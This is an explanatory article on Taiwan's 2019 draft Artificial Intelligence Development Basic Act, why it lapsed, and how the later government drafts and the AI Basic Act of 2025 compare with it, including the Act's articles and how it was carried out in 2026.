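# Taiwan's 2019 draft Artificial Intelligence Development Basic Act

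## Who introduced the 2019 bill, and what did it propose?

Twenty-one members of the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, introduced the draft Artificial Intelligence Development Basic Act (人工智慧發展基本法) in May 2019. Jason Hsu (許毓仁) of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) led the group. The bill did not become law, and Taiwan had no general statute on AI until 14 January 2026, when the AI Basic Act, which came out of a later cabinet draft, took effect.

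In 2019 Taiwan's government had an AI policy but very little AI law. It had declared 2017 the country's first year of AI, and in 2018 the Executive Yuan (the cabinet, headed by the premier) approved the Taiwan AI Action Plan, a four-year programme that guided ministries but had no force of law. In *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題及法制展望*, a survey of AI law for the Taiwan Bar Association's journal, the lawyer Hsiung (熊全迪, 2024) lists the plan's five strands: training AI specialists, running lead projects, making Taiwan an international centre for AI innovation, opening up regulations and test sites, and bringing AI into industry.

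The binding rules that existed each covered a single use of AI. In 2017 a securities trade association issued rules for automated investment advice. The financial regulator approved them, but they remained self-regulation. At the end of 2018 parliament passed an act on experiments with unmanned vehicles, creating a "sandbox" under which an approved trial of, say, a driverless car is exempt from parts of traffic, highway and aviation law. In mid-2024 Hsiung still singled it out as the statute that Taiwan had made in response to AI.

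### What a basic act does

A basic act (基本法) is a statute that sets principles and government duties in a policy field and leaves the detailed rules to other laws. English sources also call it a "fundamental act" or "basic law", so one Chinese title can have several English names. The fullest account of how this type of statute applies to AI is Chang Chung-hsin's (章忠信) 2026 article on the AI Basic Act and intellectual property, *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*. Chang, a copyright specialist who teaches at Soochow University, contrasts basic acts with operative statutes (作用法), which carry out policy by giving agencies powers and private parties obligations. Taiwanese basic acts do not usually name a competent authority, the government body responsible for carrying out the statute.

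A basic act also does not outrank other laws. When two statutes conflict in Taiwan, the more specific one generally prevails, and Chang Chung-hsin points out that basic acts are no exception. If a principle in an AI basic act conflicted with the Copyright Act, a court would still apply the Copyright Act until parliament amended it.

A basic act leaves much to other laws, including who is liable when a driverless car crashes. Under the Civil Code, the driver of a vehicle is liable for damage it causes in use, unless the driver took due care. But as Hsiung explains, it is hard to call someone who sat in the car and controlled nothing a driver, or to show that they were at fault. The victim may have to sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act over the safety of the product. A basic act could require the government to address this problem, but deciding who pays would take an amendment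 to the Civil Code or the Consumer Protection Act, or a new operative law.

The AI Basic Act of 2026 follows the pattern. In the official text, *人工智慧基本法* (Presidential Office, Taiwan, 2026), the article on principles opens with the government as its subject and sets out principles for it to follow when promoting AI research and use. Chang Chung-hsin therefore reads the act as binding public bodies, not companies or individuals. The act affects firms only through the rules that ministries later write.

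### How a member's bill moves through parliament

Both the cabinet and individual legislators can propose laws in Taiwan. A legislator needs at least 15 co-signers for a bill. The Procedure Committee then puts the bill on the agenda of a plenary sitting, where a clerk reads out its title as the first reading. The chamber normally then sends the bill to a committee for examination. If the parties disagree over the result, their caucuses negotiate. At second reading, the full chamber debates the text and votes on its articles. At third reading, legislators can change only the wording, unless the text contradicts itself, the constitution or another law. They then vote on the whole bill, and if it passes, the president promulgates it.

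The AI Basic Act completed every stage of the legislative process. Two committees, one for education and culture and one for transportation, considered it jointly in May 2025. Cross-party negotiations followed, during which the Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese civil society group, criticized the draft in *Is Anyone There?*. The act passed its third reading on 23 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. A bill lapses if it has not completed these stages when parliament's four-year term ends, and the term in which Hsu introduced the 2019 bill ended on 31 January 2020.

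### The sponsors and the date

The attribution to Hsu comes from Chang Chung-hsin, who cites the parliamentary record for a May 2019 bill by "Hsu Yu-jen and others, 21 in all" (Overall No. 1021, Member's Bill No. 23371; 院總第1021號委員提案第23371號). Hsu Yu-jen is Jason Hsu's Chinese name. Hsu held a nationwide party-list seat for the KMT from February 2016 to January 2020, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the majority and the cabinet. Chang names none of the other 20, so the citation doesn't show whether anyone from the ruling party signed.

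Chang gives only the month, but the serial number is consistent with it, since members' bills are numbered in sequence. Liu (2020), in *人工智慧之公法學研究*, a master's thesis on AI and public law, cites a different members' bill, No. 23197, from the papers for a sitting on 24 April 2019. Hsu's bill is 174 numbers later, about where a bill from the following weeks should be. The other half of the reference, No. 1021, seems to mark a subject group. The same group number appears on a 2018 bill on protecting sensitive technology, serial number 22118, and on an AI bill that the Taiwan People's Party put forward in 2022. The 2018 bill's numbers are in the header of *Sensitive Science and Technology Protection Bill*, the English translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

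Kao Chia-yu (高嘉瑜) of the DPP could not have introduced the 2019 bill, because Kao was a Taipei city councillor until 31 January 2020 and entered parliament the next day. Kao was a member of parliament when a second bill of the same title followed in 2020, but Hsiung, who lists that bill, does not name its sponsors.

Chang Chung-hsin also calls Hsu's bill the first legislative proposal on AI. It was the first to propose a framework for the whole field, but parliament had already passed the unmanned vehicle act in 2018, which Hsiung counts as AI legislation.

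### What is known of its contents

Neither Chang Chung-hsin nor Hsiung describes any of the bill's articles. Chang records its title, lead sponsor, number of signatories, month and reference, and Hsiung records its title and year. Neither says how the bill defined AI, which body it would have made responsible, or what it would have had the government do about funding, training, data or experiments. They also don't say whether it dealt with ethics, privacy, safety, liability or the effects of AI on work. Readers can check these points in the bill as parliament printed it, under No. 23371.

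Judging by its title, the bill would probably have placed duties on government and none directly on private firms, as basic acts ordinarily do. PPC Land's trade-press article *Taiwan drafts AI basic act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps* describes all the AI bills before parliament since 2019 as basic acts, confined to high-level principles and ethical considerations. That is consistent with the title, but it is a loose summary of many bills, and at least one of them, a Taiwan People's Party draft of December 2023, was not called a basic act and had "management" as well as development in its title.

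The word "development" in the 2019 title suggests that Hsu and the co-sponsors wanted to promote the industry, which would have matched the Action Plan. But the title doesn't show how far they meant to balance promotion with safeguards, and neither do later bills, since bills with similar titles can differ in substance. Chang Chung-hsin quotes two of the competing versions of the AI Basic Act drafted in 2025, which had nearly identical titles. One, from Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲) and 17 other legislators, made protection of intellectual property a principle of AI development. Another, from Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞) and 36 others, would have had officials give priority to new technologies and services when laws conflicted. The bills of 2020 and March 2024 had exactly the same title as Hsu's, but their articles may have been different.

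### The foundation draft

The 2019 bill is most easily confused with a 2023 draft by a private body, the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation (人工智慧法律國際研究基金會). That draft is titled "Artificial Intelligence Basic Act", without the word "development". Its drafters, Li-Ching Chang, 周伯翰 and seven colleagues, argued in a law journal article, *臺灣人工智慧基本法制定之必要與倡議*, that AI would bring Taiwan benefits but also invasions of privacy, discrimination, changes in employment and unfair competition, so the country should set out its values and national policy in a basic act. They also wanted Taiwanese law to keep pace with international norms.

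The draft published with an explanatory statement as *人工智慧基本法草案總說明及草案條文* (2023) cannot be a reprint of Hsu's bill, because the statement cites the European Union's draft AI Act, which the European Commission first proposed in April 2021. The draft is easy to mistake for a government document because the drafters wrote it in the cabinet's voice. They refer to the Executive Yuan, which approved the AI Action Plan in 2018, as "this Yuan" (本院).

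Wang, one of the nine drafters, found in *人工智慧倫理規範的立法* that the ethical principles in the foundation draft and in the first government draft, by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), differed little from those of other major countries. But Wang disagreed with how both drafts turned these principles into articles.

On 19 March 2024, KMT legislators presented a draft AI basic act at a joint news conference with the foundation. The legislator Wu Tsung-hsien (吳宗憲) said the draft was meant to ease fears of AI replacing people at work and to encourage the public to see AI as a useful tool, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. This is probably the March 2024 bill that Hsiung lists as the Artificial Intelligence Development Basic Act. If so, the foundation backed a bill in parliament with the same name as the 2019 bill.

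That overlap makes it hard to tell which bill one English-language description refers to. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for practising lawyers, reports that a "Basic Act for Developments of Artificial Intelligence" had been proposed to parliament, to set out fundamental principles and have the government promote the technology, but that parliament had not reviewed it. The English name closely translates the title shared by the bills of 2019, 2020 and 2024, and is a poorer match for the foundation's own text. The guide treats the draft as still pending, which in 2024 fits the March bill better than one from a parliament that had dissolved four years earlier. But another edition of Chambers has almost the same passage word for word, so the contributors may have reused an old description from year to year. The passage could describe any of the three bills, so it is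 weak evidence for what Hsu proposed.

### Ko Chih-en's government bill of 2019

In August 2025 the KMT legislator Ko Chih-en (柯志恩) criticised the cabinet for not presenting an AI bill. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Ko said that the administration of Tsai Ing-wen, president from 2016 to 2024, had unveiled a draft AI fundamental act in 2019. If so, there would have been two bills that year, one from the government and one from Hsu's group.

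The chronology in other sources doesn't fit a 2019 bill. According to Chang Chung-hsin, the NSTC started planning a draft in 2024 and sent it to the cabinet for review on 22 October of that year. Hsiung cites press reports from May 2023 that a cabinet draft might be ready by that September. This dates the government's intention earlier than Chang does, but still four years after the supposed bill.

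In 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the NSTC's predecessor, issued research guidelines for people developing AI, without an accompanying bill. The guidelines are based on three values (human-centred AI, sustainable development, and diversity and inclusion), from which the ministry derived eight points for researchers to observe, including fairness, safety, privacy, explainability and accountability. *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' criticism of the NSTC draft, also dates the ministry's guidelines to 2019 and places the draft law later, under the NSTC.

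Ko may have confused the guidelines with Hsu's bill, and so credited the DPP government with a proposal led by a member of Ko's own party. The newspaper paraphrases the remark rather than quoting it, so the mistake could also be the newspaper's.

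## Why did the bill stall, and why did a government draft take until 2025?

The 2019 bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended on 31 January 2020, eight to nine months after Hsu's group introduced it. Under Article 13 of the Law Governing the Legislative Yuan's Power (立法院職權行使法), a new parliament does not continue with business that the old one left undecided, except for budgets, final accounts and citizens' petitions.

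To revive a lapsed bill, someone has to introduce it again, with a new number and new co-signers. Hsu left parliament at the end of that term, so someone else had to introduce the 2020 bill of the same title.

### How far the bill got

Chang Chung-hsin cites a members' bill number, which shows that parliament registered the bill. But neither Chang nor Hsiung mentions a referral to committee, a hearing or a vote.

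The bill probably reached first reading. The Procedure Committee had kept bills off the agenda in some earlier parliaments, but in 2012 the KMT, then the majority party, promised to stop blocking them there at will. *重新檢視立法院常設委員會在立法過程的重要性* (Sheng and Huang, 2024), a statistical study of bills that reached first reading in the 2012–2016 and 2016–2020 parliaments, mentions this promise.

Parliament probably never held a public hearing on the bill. On 14 May 2025 the KMT legislator Ko Ju-chun told a joint committee meeting that a hearing Ko had called four weeks earlier was parliament's first on an AI basic act, according to the Legislative Yuan's record of the meeting, *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025). PPC Land writes that parliament has discussed AI bills since 2019, but this may only mean that legislators have been introducing them since then.

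### Why it probably went no further

No source explains why parliament did not act on this bill before it lapsed. The best evidence is what happened to other bills in the same parliament.

Sheng and Huang followed 5,727 bills from the 2016–2020 term. Committees never scheduled 48.2% of them for examination. Of the 2,967 they did schedule, about 80% got out of committee. Overall, 29.2% of the bills succeeded, meaning that they passed and the final law included at least some of their substance. Getting onto a committee's agenda was therefore the largest hurdle. Two conveners (召集委員) in each committee, elected by its members every session, set that agenda.

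Hsu's bill came late in the parliamentary term, which hurt its chances. May 2019 was the last month of the seventh of eight sessions. Parliament had one more regular session before the election of 11 January 2020, from September to December, when it also had to deal with the annual budget. Sheng and Huang estimated how a bill's timing affected its chances, controlling for who proposed it, which committee received it, and several other features. The odds that a committee would schedule a bill from the last two sessions were about 83% lower than for a bill from the first session, and about 64% lower than for one from the middle of the term.

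The cabinet also had no version of the bill in 2019. Committee conveners usually wait for the cabinet's text before scheduling legislators' bills on the same law, because ministries have far more drafting staff and a cabinet text saves the committee time.

Sheng and Huang's coefficients give a rough estimate of how these factors together affected a bill's chance of being scheduled. A new law proposed by a KMT legislator in the last two sessions, with no similar bill pending and no cabinet version, had about a 25% chance in the Education and Culture Committee, one of the two that handled the AI bills of 2025. In the Economics Committee, it had about a 15% chance. A cabinet bill on the same subject would have raised the first figure to nearly 40%. These are averages for bills of that kind, so they can't show what a convener thought of this one, but they make its failure unsurprising even if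 nobody opposed it.

Hsu's membership of the opposition KMT is a weaker explanation than it seems, because committees left 47% of KMT bills unscheduled in that term, compared with 52% of bills from the governing DPP. Each committee usually has one convener from each of the two main parties, and conveners tend to favour their own party's bills. The DPP had filed nearly twice as many bills, so a larger share of them went unscheduled. Its majority did help its bills at the next stage, when committee members voted on whether to advance them.

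The majority could still have stopped the bill without a public vote. Taiwan's parliament can block a bill at several stages before second reading (Chiou and Lee 2013, *立法院消極議程控制的邏輯與經驗分析，1993-2011*). But there is no evidence that the DPP tried to block this one.

### The guidelines of September 2019

In the last week of September 2019, while the bill was pending, the Ministry of Science and Technology published its AI Technology R&D Guidelines, which did not need parliament's approval. The guidelines set out three values and eight points for researchers. The ministry had worked on them with four universities, according to Strong (2019) in *Taiwan science ministry and universities launch AI development guidelines*, a Taiwan News report.

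The guidelines did much less than a basic act, which would have bound the whole government, including ministries outside the science ministry's authority. But the science ministry could issue guidelines within months and revise them without a vote.

The cabinet may have sent no bill because the ministry preferred guidelines to a statute. The dates are consistent with this, but neither Chang Chung-hsin nor the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) gives it as a reason. AI law may also not have seemed urgent in 2019. Strong reports that legislators' complaint about AI policy that week was about the workforce. They doubted that the ministry had done enough to prepare for the 100,000 jobs that the AI sector was expected to need filled over five years.

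### New bills and a late government draft, 2020–2024

The 2020 bill did not pass either. In September 2022 the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), an opposition party with five seats, introduced an Artificial Intelligence Development Act (人工智慧發展法, No. 28966). Chang calls it the first AI bill from a party. A party caucus can propose a bill in its own name without 15 co-signers. The TPP had too few legislators to supply that many itself.

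Chang includes in the history of the AI Basic Act a hearing that parliament's Education and Culture Committee held on 19 December 2022. The hearing was about teaching about fraud and money laundering in schools, and its title listed AI as one of six topics, with virtual currency, digital assets, digital human rights, financial technology and the metaverse. It was hardly a hearing on the TPP's bill, so it does not contradict Ko Ju-chun's claim to have held the first hearing on a basic act.

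OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before that hearing. The TPP's bill and the bills of 2019 and 2020 all predated ChatGPT, so some legislators had wanted an AI law before the public excitement about chatbots. According to PPC Land, the NSTC, the science ministry's successor, responded to generative AI with programmes such as the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, a Taiwanese language model. The press reported from May 2023 that a cabinet draft was coming. This order of events supports the idea that the cabinet had felt little urgency before ChatGPT, though no official is on record as saying so.

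The cabinet had not produced a draft by September 2023, the reported target. When the parliamentary term ended on 31 January 2024, the bills from 2020 and 2022 expired under the lapse rule, as did a TPP bill from December 2023. KMT legislators presented their own AI bill in March 2024, and the TPP had another before the new parliament that autumn.

MODA's official history leaves out 2023. According to it, the NSTC planned the act in 2024 and consulted industry, other agencies and academics, while the cabinet held meetings between ministries to agree on the provisions. The talk of a draft in 2023 may have referred to preliminary work, and MODA may count only from the start of formal drafting. The government took 27 months to get a bill to parliament if we count from May 2023, but at most 20 on MODA's dating.

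The NSTC published its draft on 15 July 2024. Shan's *NSTC proposes draft act to manage AI development* described it as a law to manage the development and risks of AI applications. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights saw it as an attempt to catch up with international efforts to regulate AI. The NSTC sent the draft to the cabinet that October.

### The handover to MODA

Four months later, on 26 February 2025, the cabinet moved the draft from the NSTC to MODA. According to Chang Chung-hsin, it did so because AI raised questions of national security, high-risk uses could affect people's rights, and MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. MODA took over the legislative work and the later interpretation of the articles, and began studying a framework for classifying AI by risk.

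The reasons for the transfer in February 2025 were sensible, but they already applied in July 2024, when the NSTC's draft provided for the government to classify AI applications by risk, as Shan reported. The cabinet could have given the work to MODA, which had existed since 2022, from the start. Instead, MODA took over the draft after the NSTC had finished its consultations, and the draft reached parliament six months later.

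### Parliament starts without the cabinet

By then the opposition could proceed without a government text. The KMT had 46.0% of the seats in the parliament elected in 2024 and the DPP had 45.1%, so the TPP's votes could give either party a majority. Ko Ju-chun, a convener of the Education and Culture Committee, had his own bill.

Ko held the hearing on 16 April 2025. On 14 May the committee met jointly with the Transportation Committee to consider seven bills, all led by legislators from the opposition KMT and all titled Artificial Intelligence Basic Act. The meeting was for questions only. The cabinet still had no draft of its own, but it supplied a written report expressing reservations about setting up a new national AI strategy committee, as Ko wanted.

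This was unusual, because conveners normally wait for the cabinet. Sheng and Huang's findings suggest one reason it was easier in 2025 than in 2019. A committee is more likely to schedule a subject with many pending bills, because it can deal with them together and their number is a sign that the subject is ripe for legislation. Hsu's 2019 bill was the first of its kind. The same study found that bills in large groups have more trouble getting out of committee and more often need cross-party negotiation, as happened in 2025.

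The committees reviewed the bills on 11 June. DPP legislators asked that MODA submit the cabinet's version by 15 July, and the committees agreed to resume the review after that. No draft had arrived by that date. When the committees met again on 4 August, they agreed on only the title and three provisions, the Taipei Times reported. The provisions covered the government's duty to promote AI technology, incentives for industry, and a mechanism for sharing open data to train AI. The committees left most of the rest to negotiations between the party caucuses.

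### Who caused the delay?

The KMT blamed the cabinet. At the August meeting, Ko Chih-en said the cabinet had produced no bill in more than six years, despite pressure from the opposition. Officials had told the legislators that ministries still needed to negotiate, and Ko said, "I don't buy it." Another KMT legislator, Huang Chien-hao (黃健豪), said the bill had been on hold for eight years. Huang complained that officials seemed ill-prepared for questions on labour rights, data sharing, child protection and tax. On personal data, they had replied that they could only "assist", because the agency responsible for the Personal Data Protection Act had no further authority. The DPP legislators at the meeting made no remarks.

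The cabinet's explanation had some merit. The act covers public investment, government data, personal data, intellectual property and industrial policy, which belong to different ministries. The officials' answer on personal data, which Huang took as obstruction, also illustrates the problem, because the agency involved could not promise more than its own statute allowed. MODA says it was meanwhile visiting legislators to discuss their proposals.

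The need for agreement between ministries explains only part of the delay. According to MODA, the cabinet had already held meetings to build consensus before the NSTC published its draft in July 2024, yet more than a year later officials were still citing the need for agreement. The cabinet also changed the responsible ministry partway through and missed a date that legislators from its own party had requested.

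Huang's figure of eight years is too high, however, because it starts in 2017, when the government announced its AI ambitions, two years before anyone introduced a basic act. Ko's six years start in 2019, before the cabinet had promised a bill. The government is most clearly responsible for the delay that began in 2023, when a draft was reportedly due within months.

The cabinet sent its draft to parliament on 28 August 2025, 44 days after the July deadline and 24 days after the committees finished their initial review without it.

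## How do the cabinet draft and the AI Basic Act compare with the 2019 bill?

The cabinet draft and the AI Basic Act both take the form of a basic act, as the 2019 bill did. They can't be compared with it article by article because neither Chang Chung-hsin nor Hsiung describes the provisions of Hsu's bill.

The cabinet draft and the Act drop the word "development" from their titles. This is weak evidence of a change in aims, because Article 1 of the Act still lists promoting AI research and industry before safety, digital equality and basic rights.

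### The two government drafts

The NSTC published its draft in July 2024 for 60 days of public consultation. That draft had 18 articles, according to *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), a notice from the Taipei law firm TIPLO. The cabinet draft of August 2025 had 17 articles. *New Development* (2025), a client alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes it as a slightly revised version of the NSTC text.

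Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*, also from a law firm, summarizes the cabinet draft article by article. The draft defined AI and set out seven principles, then required the government to support the industry, set up "sandboxes" for experiments, work with companies and other countries, and teach people about AI. The next articles, on risk, covered preventing harm, classifying AI uses by risk, liability for high-risk uses, and help for people who lose their jobs to AI. The remaining articles covered personal data, open data, the government's own use of AI, and a review of existing laws.

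Two of the cabinet's revisions addressed objections that the Judicial Reform Foundation had raised in 2024. The NSTC draft exempted research and development from liability rules until the AI was in use, and the foundation warned that companies could escape liability by calling a product a trial. The cabinet kept the exemption but excluded real-world testing and any product or service based on the research from it. The NSTC draft also provided only that ministries "may" write risk rules for their sectors, while the cabinet draft required them to do so where needed.

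The cabinet draft appears not to have named a competent authority, although PPC Land reported that it gave MODA that role. Neither Lee and Li's summary of all 17 articles nor the list of the first 16 in TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025) includes an article naming one. Chang Chung-hsin also writes that the draft left this out, as basic acts usually do.

The mistake is understandable because MODA wrote the draft, as Tseng and Cheng (2025) point out in *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. MODA was also to write the risk framework, and ministries would have had to consult MODA on how to apply the act where existing laws had no relevant provisions.

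### What parliament changed

Parliament passed the act on 23 December 2025 with 20 articles. Four of them cover subjects that had no article of their own in the cabinet draft: the competent authority (Article 2), a national AI strategy committee (Article 6), cooperation on talent and infrastructure (Article 8) and budgets (Article 9). Parliament dropped a separate article on standards for making AI decisions verifiable and keeping them under human control, but kept human oversight among the principles.

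Article 2 makes the NSTC the competent authority. KMT and TPP legislators adopted it over the objections of DPP members, who argued that basic laws traditionally don't name such an authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). Chang Chung-hsin links the provision to six members' bills.

The choice partly reversed the cabinet's February 2025 decision to move the act from the NSTC to MODA. Ministries must now consult the NSTC when existing law has no rule for an AI question. But Article 2 also leaves each ministry in charge of AI in its own field, and MODA kept the risk framework, so the NSTC does not control AI policy across government.

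The committee came from two of the same bills, those of Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄, a different legislator from Jason Hsu). The cabinet had argued that existing arrangements between ministries could handle an AI emergency, or that its meetings on digital law could take up the subject. Three ministers without portfolio chaired those meetings, which had separate groups for AI law, personal data, data innovation and digital services. Parliament was not persuaded, and Article 6 requires the premier to convene a committee of experts, industry and civil society representatives, ministers and local government heads. The committee coordinates and supervises AI policy nationwide and adopts national guidelines for AI development, but outside emergencies it is required to meet only once a year.

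Parliament also seems to have added the Act's two-year deadline for the government to revise other laws. The Judicial Reform Foundation had complained that the NSTC draft had no deadline, although Taiwan's basic acts on communications, Indigenous peoples and the ocean set deadlines of two or three years. None of the law firms' summaries of the cabinet draft mentions one. The Act took effect on promulgation, whereas the cabinet draft would have let the cabinet choose the date.

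| | NSTC draft, July 2024 | Cabinet draft, August 2025 | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Competent authority | None | None | NSTC |
| Body to consult where existing law is silent | NSTC | MODA | NSTC |
| Conflict between new technology and other laws | Interpretation should not hinder new technology | No clause in the summaries | New technology has priority, within the principles |
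| Research exempt from liability rules | All work before application | Not real-world tests, products or services | Same as the cabinet draft |
| Deadline for revising laws | None | None in the summaries | Two years |

### How the Act works

Article 3 defines AI as a system capable of autonomous operation that uses input or sensing, machine learning and algorithms to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 4 then sets seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI:

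- Sustainable development and well-being, including training to help people adapt.
- Human autonomy, which covers basic rights, cultural values and human oversight.
- Privacy and data governance. The government should keep the use of personal data to a minimum while opening up non-sensitive data.
- Security and safety.
- Transparency and explainability, through suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output.
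- Fairness and non-discrimination, with bias avoided "as far as possible".
- Accountability, both inside organizations and towards society.

Article 5 requires the government to prevent uses of AI that break the law by harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or by damaging public order, national security or the environment. It also covers unlawful bias, false advertising, misinformation and fakery. The duty is on the government, although Focus Taiwan describes the article as a rule that AI applications must not cause such harm.

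Under Article 16, MODA draws up a risk classification framework based on international standards. Each ministry uses the framework to write rules for its sector where the risks warrant them, and helps companies write their own guidelines. If a use causes one of the harms in Article 5, the ministry must restrict or ban it "in accordance with laws and regulations". The Act has no penalties, so in practice a ministry needs powers from another statute. Chang Chung-hsin therefore classes the Act as soft law, like the approaches of Japan and Singapore, in contrast to the EU and South Korea, whose AI laws carry penalties.

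The provision closest to a duty on companies is Article 5, which requires clear warnings on any AI product that a ministry, after consulting MODA, finds to be a high-risk application. The article doesn't specify who must add the warnings, though presumably the supplier would, and there is no penalty for omitting them.

The government must budget generously for AI within its means and publish results every year, and it may offer subsidies, investment and tax breaks (Articles 9 and 10). Article 13 requires it to make data easier to share and reuse, and to improve the data available for AI while protecting intellectual property. For high-risk uses, Article 17 requires it to clarify who is liable and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. It must also help people who lose their jobs to AI find work (Article 15) and assess the risks of its own AI use (Article 19).

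None of this gives individuals a right they can enforce, which was the Judicial Reform Foundation's main objection. The foundation wanted rights to an explanation of automated decisions and to opt out of them, along with a list of banned uses. A basic act can include enforceable rights. As the foundation noted, Taiwan's Educational Fundamental Act gives students rights and requires remedies when schools infringe them. Chang Chung-hsin agrees that the lack of defined rights is a worse flaw than the lack of penalties.

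### New technology and conflicting laws

Under Article 11, when rules on AI research and use conflict with other rules, officials must interpret and apply them in a way that prioritizes new technologies and services, as long as this is consistent with the Article 4 principles.

Chang Chung-hsin attributes the article to the bills of Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen, not to the cabinet. But of the two texts Chang quotes, only Ko's gives priority to new technology. Before Ko's bill, the NSTC draft had required officials to interpret laws so as not to hinder new technology, within the draft's core principles, according to K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024). The cabinet seems to have dropped that clause, and parliament then adopted a stronger one.

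The Taiwan Association for Human Rights had warned that the NSTC's 2024 clause could place the act above the Personal Data Protection Act and the laws on medical devices and financial supervision. The condition about the Article 4 principles does not resolve this objection, because that clause had a similar condition.

Chang Chung-hsin gives a better answer, which is that a basic act does not outrank more specific laws. By this reasoning, Article 11 could not override the Copyright Act or specific rules on personal data. Chang tests the point with student theses, which the National Central Library must let visitors read on its premises even if the author objects. Chang would "rather believe" that the library could not also use Article 11 to train a language model on the theses without permission, because doing so would violate the Article 4 principles.

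This makes a wholesale override of data protection law unlikely. But many statutes leave officials room for interpretation, and an official choosing between two permissible readings could cite Article 11 to justify the one that suits developers. New laws could also strengthen the priority. MODA has drafted a data innovation bill that defines government data to include material agencies have obtained from others. Chang warns that agencies might combine that definition with Article 11 to release works whose copyright belongs to someone else.

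Article 11 also requires the government to "provide" fair use (合理使用), meaning lawful use without the copyright owner's permission, for AI development. Chang objects that the government has no power to provide it, since parliament defines the exceptions and courts apply the general test to individual cases. The government could propose an amendment to the Copyright Act or, as Chang prefers, use its subsidies to help developers pay for licences.

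### What the government had carried out by late 2026

A resolution that parliament passed with the Act set the first deadline, giving MODA and other ministries three months to assess the effects of AI, including on human rights. MODA's human rights assessment, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), used 38 questionnaires in which experts and agencies scored 18 risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Multiplying the two gave a risk score of up to 25. AI that makes cyberattacks easier scored highest, at 19.11, followed by illegal or harmful content and deepfakes. Intellectual property scored lowest, at 13.39.

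The ministry warned that the scores were the relative judgments of one group of experts at one time, and that the short deadline had left little time to hear from the people most affected. The assessment identified possible problems but created no new protections, and the ministry described the experts' recommendations as ideas for further study, not government commitments.

The strategy committee took longer to set up. In May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai (卓榮泰) announced that the cabinet would form it and that the NSTC would draft the national guidelines for the committee to review, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). Cho gave agencies until July to assess the risks of their own AI use and a year to set up internal controls, and he gave ministries until January 2028 to write rules for their sectors.

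The committee first met on 23 June, five months after the Act took effect. It adopted a plan for "sovereign AI" based on local data and democratic values, to be used first in education, healthcare, finance and the courts (CNA, *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法*, 2026). Two members, the KMT mayors Chiang Wan-an (蔣萬安) of Taipei and Lu Shiow-yen (盧秀燕) of Taichung, did not attend (Chen 陳威叡, *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, 2026).

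The risk framework matters most for regulation because the ministries are supposed to base their rules on it. MODA revised its draft framework after the Act passed and consulted more experts and companies, according to its 2026 report to parliament. The framework was still awaiting cabinet approval on 21 May, and MODA's *數位發展部第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026) records the hope that approval would come by the end of the month.

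Hsieh (謝莉慧, 2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* that Su Chen-kang (蘇振綱), the NSTC's deputy head, said in September that the government would take two years after the Act's passage to establish risk management and data governance. That timeline matches the January 2028 deadline, but it does not make clear whether the cabinet had approved the framework by September.

### Did later drafters use the 2019 bill?

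There is no direct evidence that the cabinet draft or the AI Basic Act drew on the 2019 bill. Chang Chung-hsin begins the history of the Act with Hsu's bill but does not trace any provision to it. The legislators' bills that Chang connects to particular articles date from 2024 and 2025. Chang credits the TPP with the incentives in Article 10, but that link is uncertain because the cabinet draft already offered subsidies and tax benefits.

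MODA's official history doesn't mention Hsu's bill and describes legislators' involvement only from April 2025. K&L Gates reported that, for its seven principles, the NSTC cited foreign and international documents, including the OECD's recommendation on AI, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the 2022 American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The science ministry's guidelines of September 2019 are a more likely Taiwanese source for the principles than Hsu's bill. Hsiung lists eight points in the guidelines, which become almost exactly the Act's seven principles if transparency and explainability are combined. This does not prove copying, because similar lists were common internationally, but nothing known about the bill matches the principles as closely.

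Hsu's bill could still have had an indirect influence. Legislators reused its title in 2020 and 2024, and may have reused some of its text. The Act's competent authority, its committee and the priority for new technology came from members' bills. Comparing the printed text of bill No. 23371 with the bills of 2020, 2024 and 2025 would show whether any distinctive wording survived.
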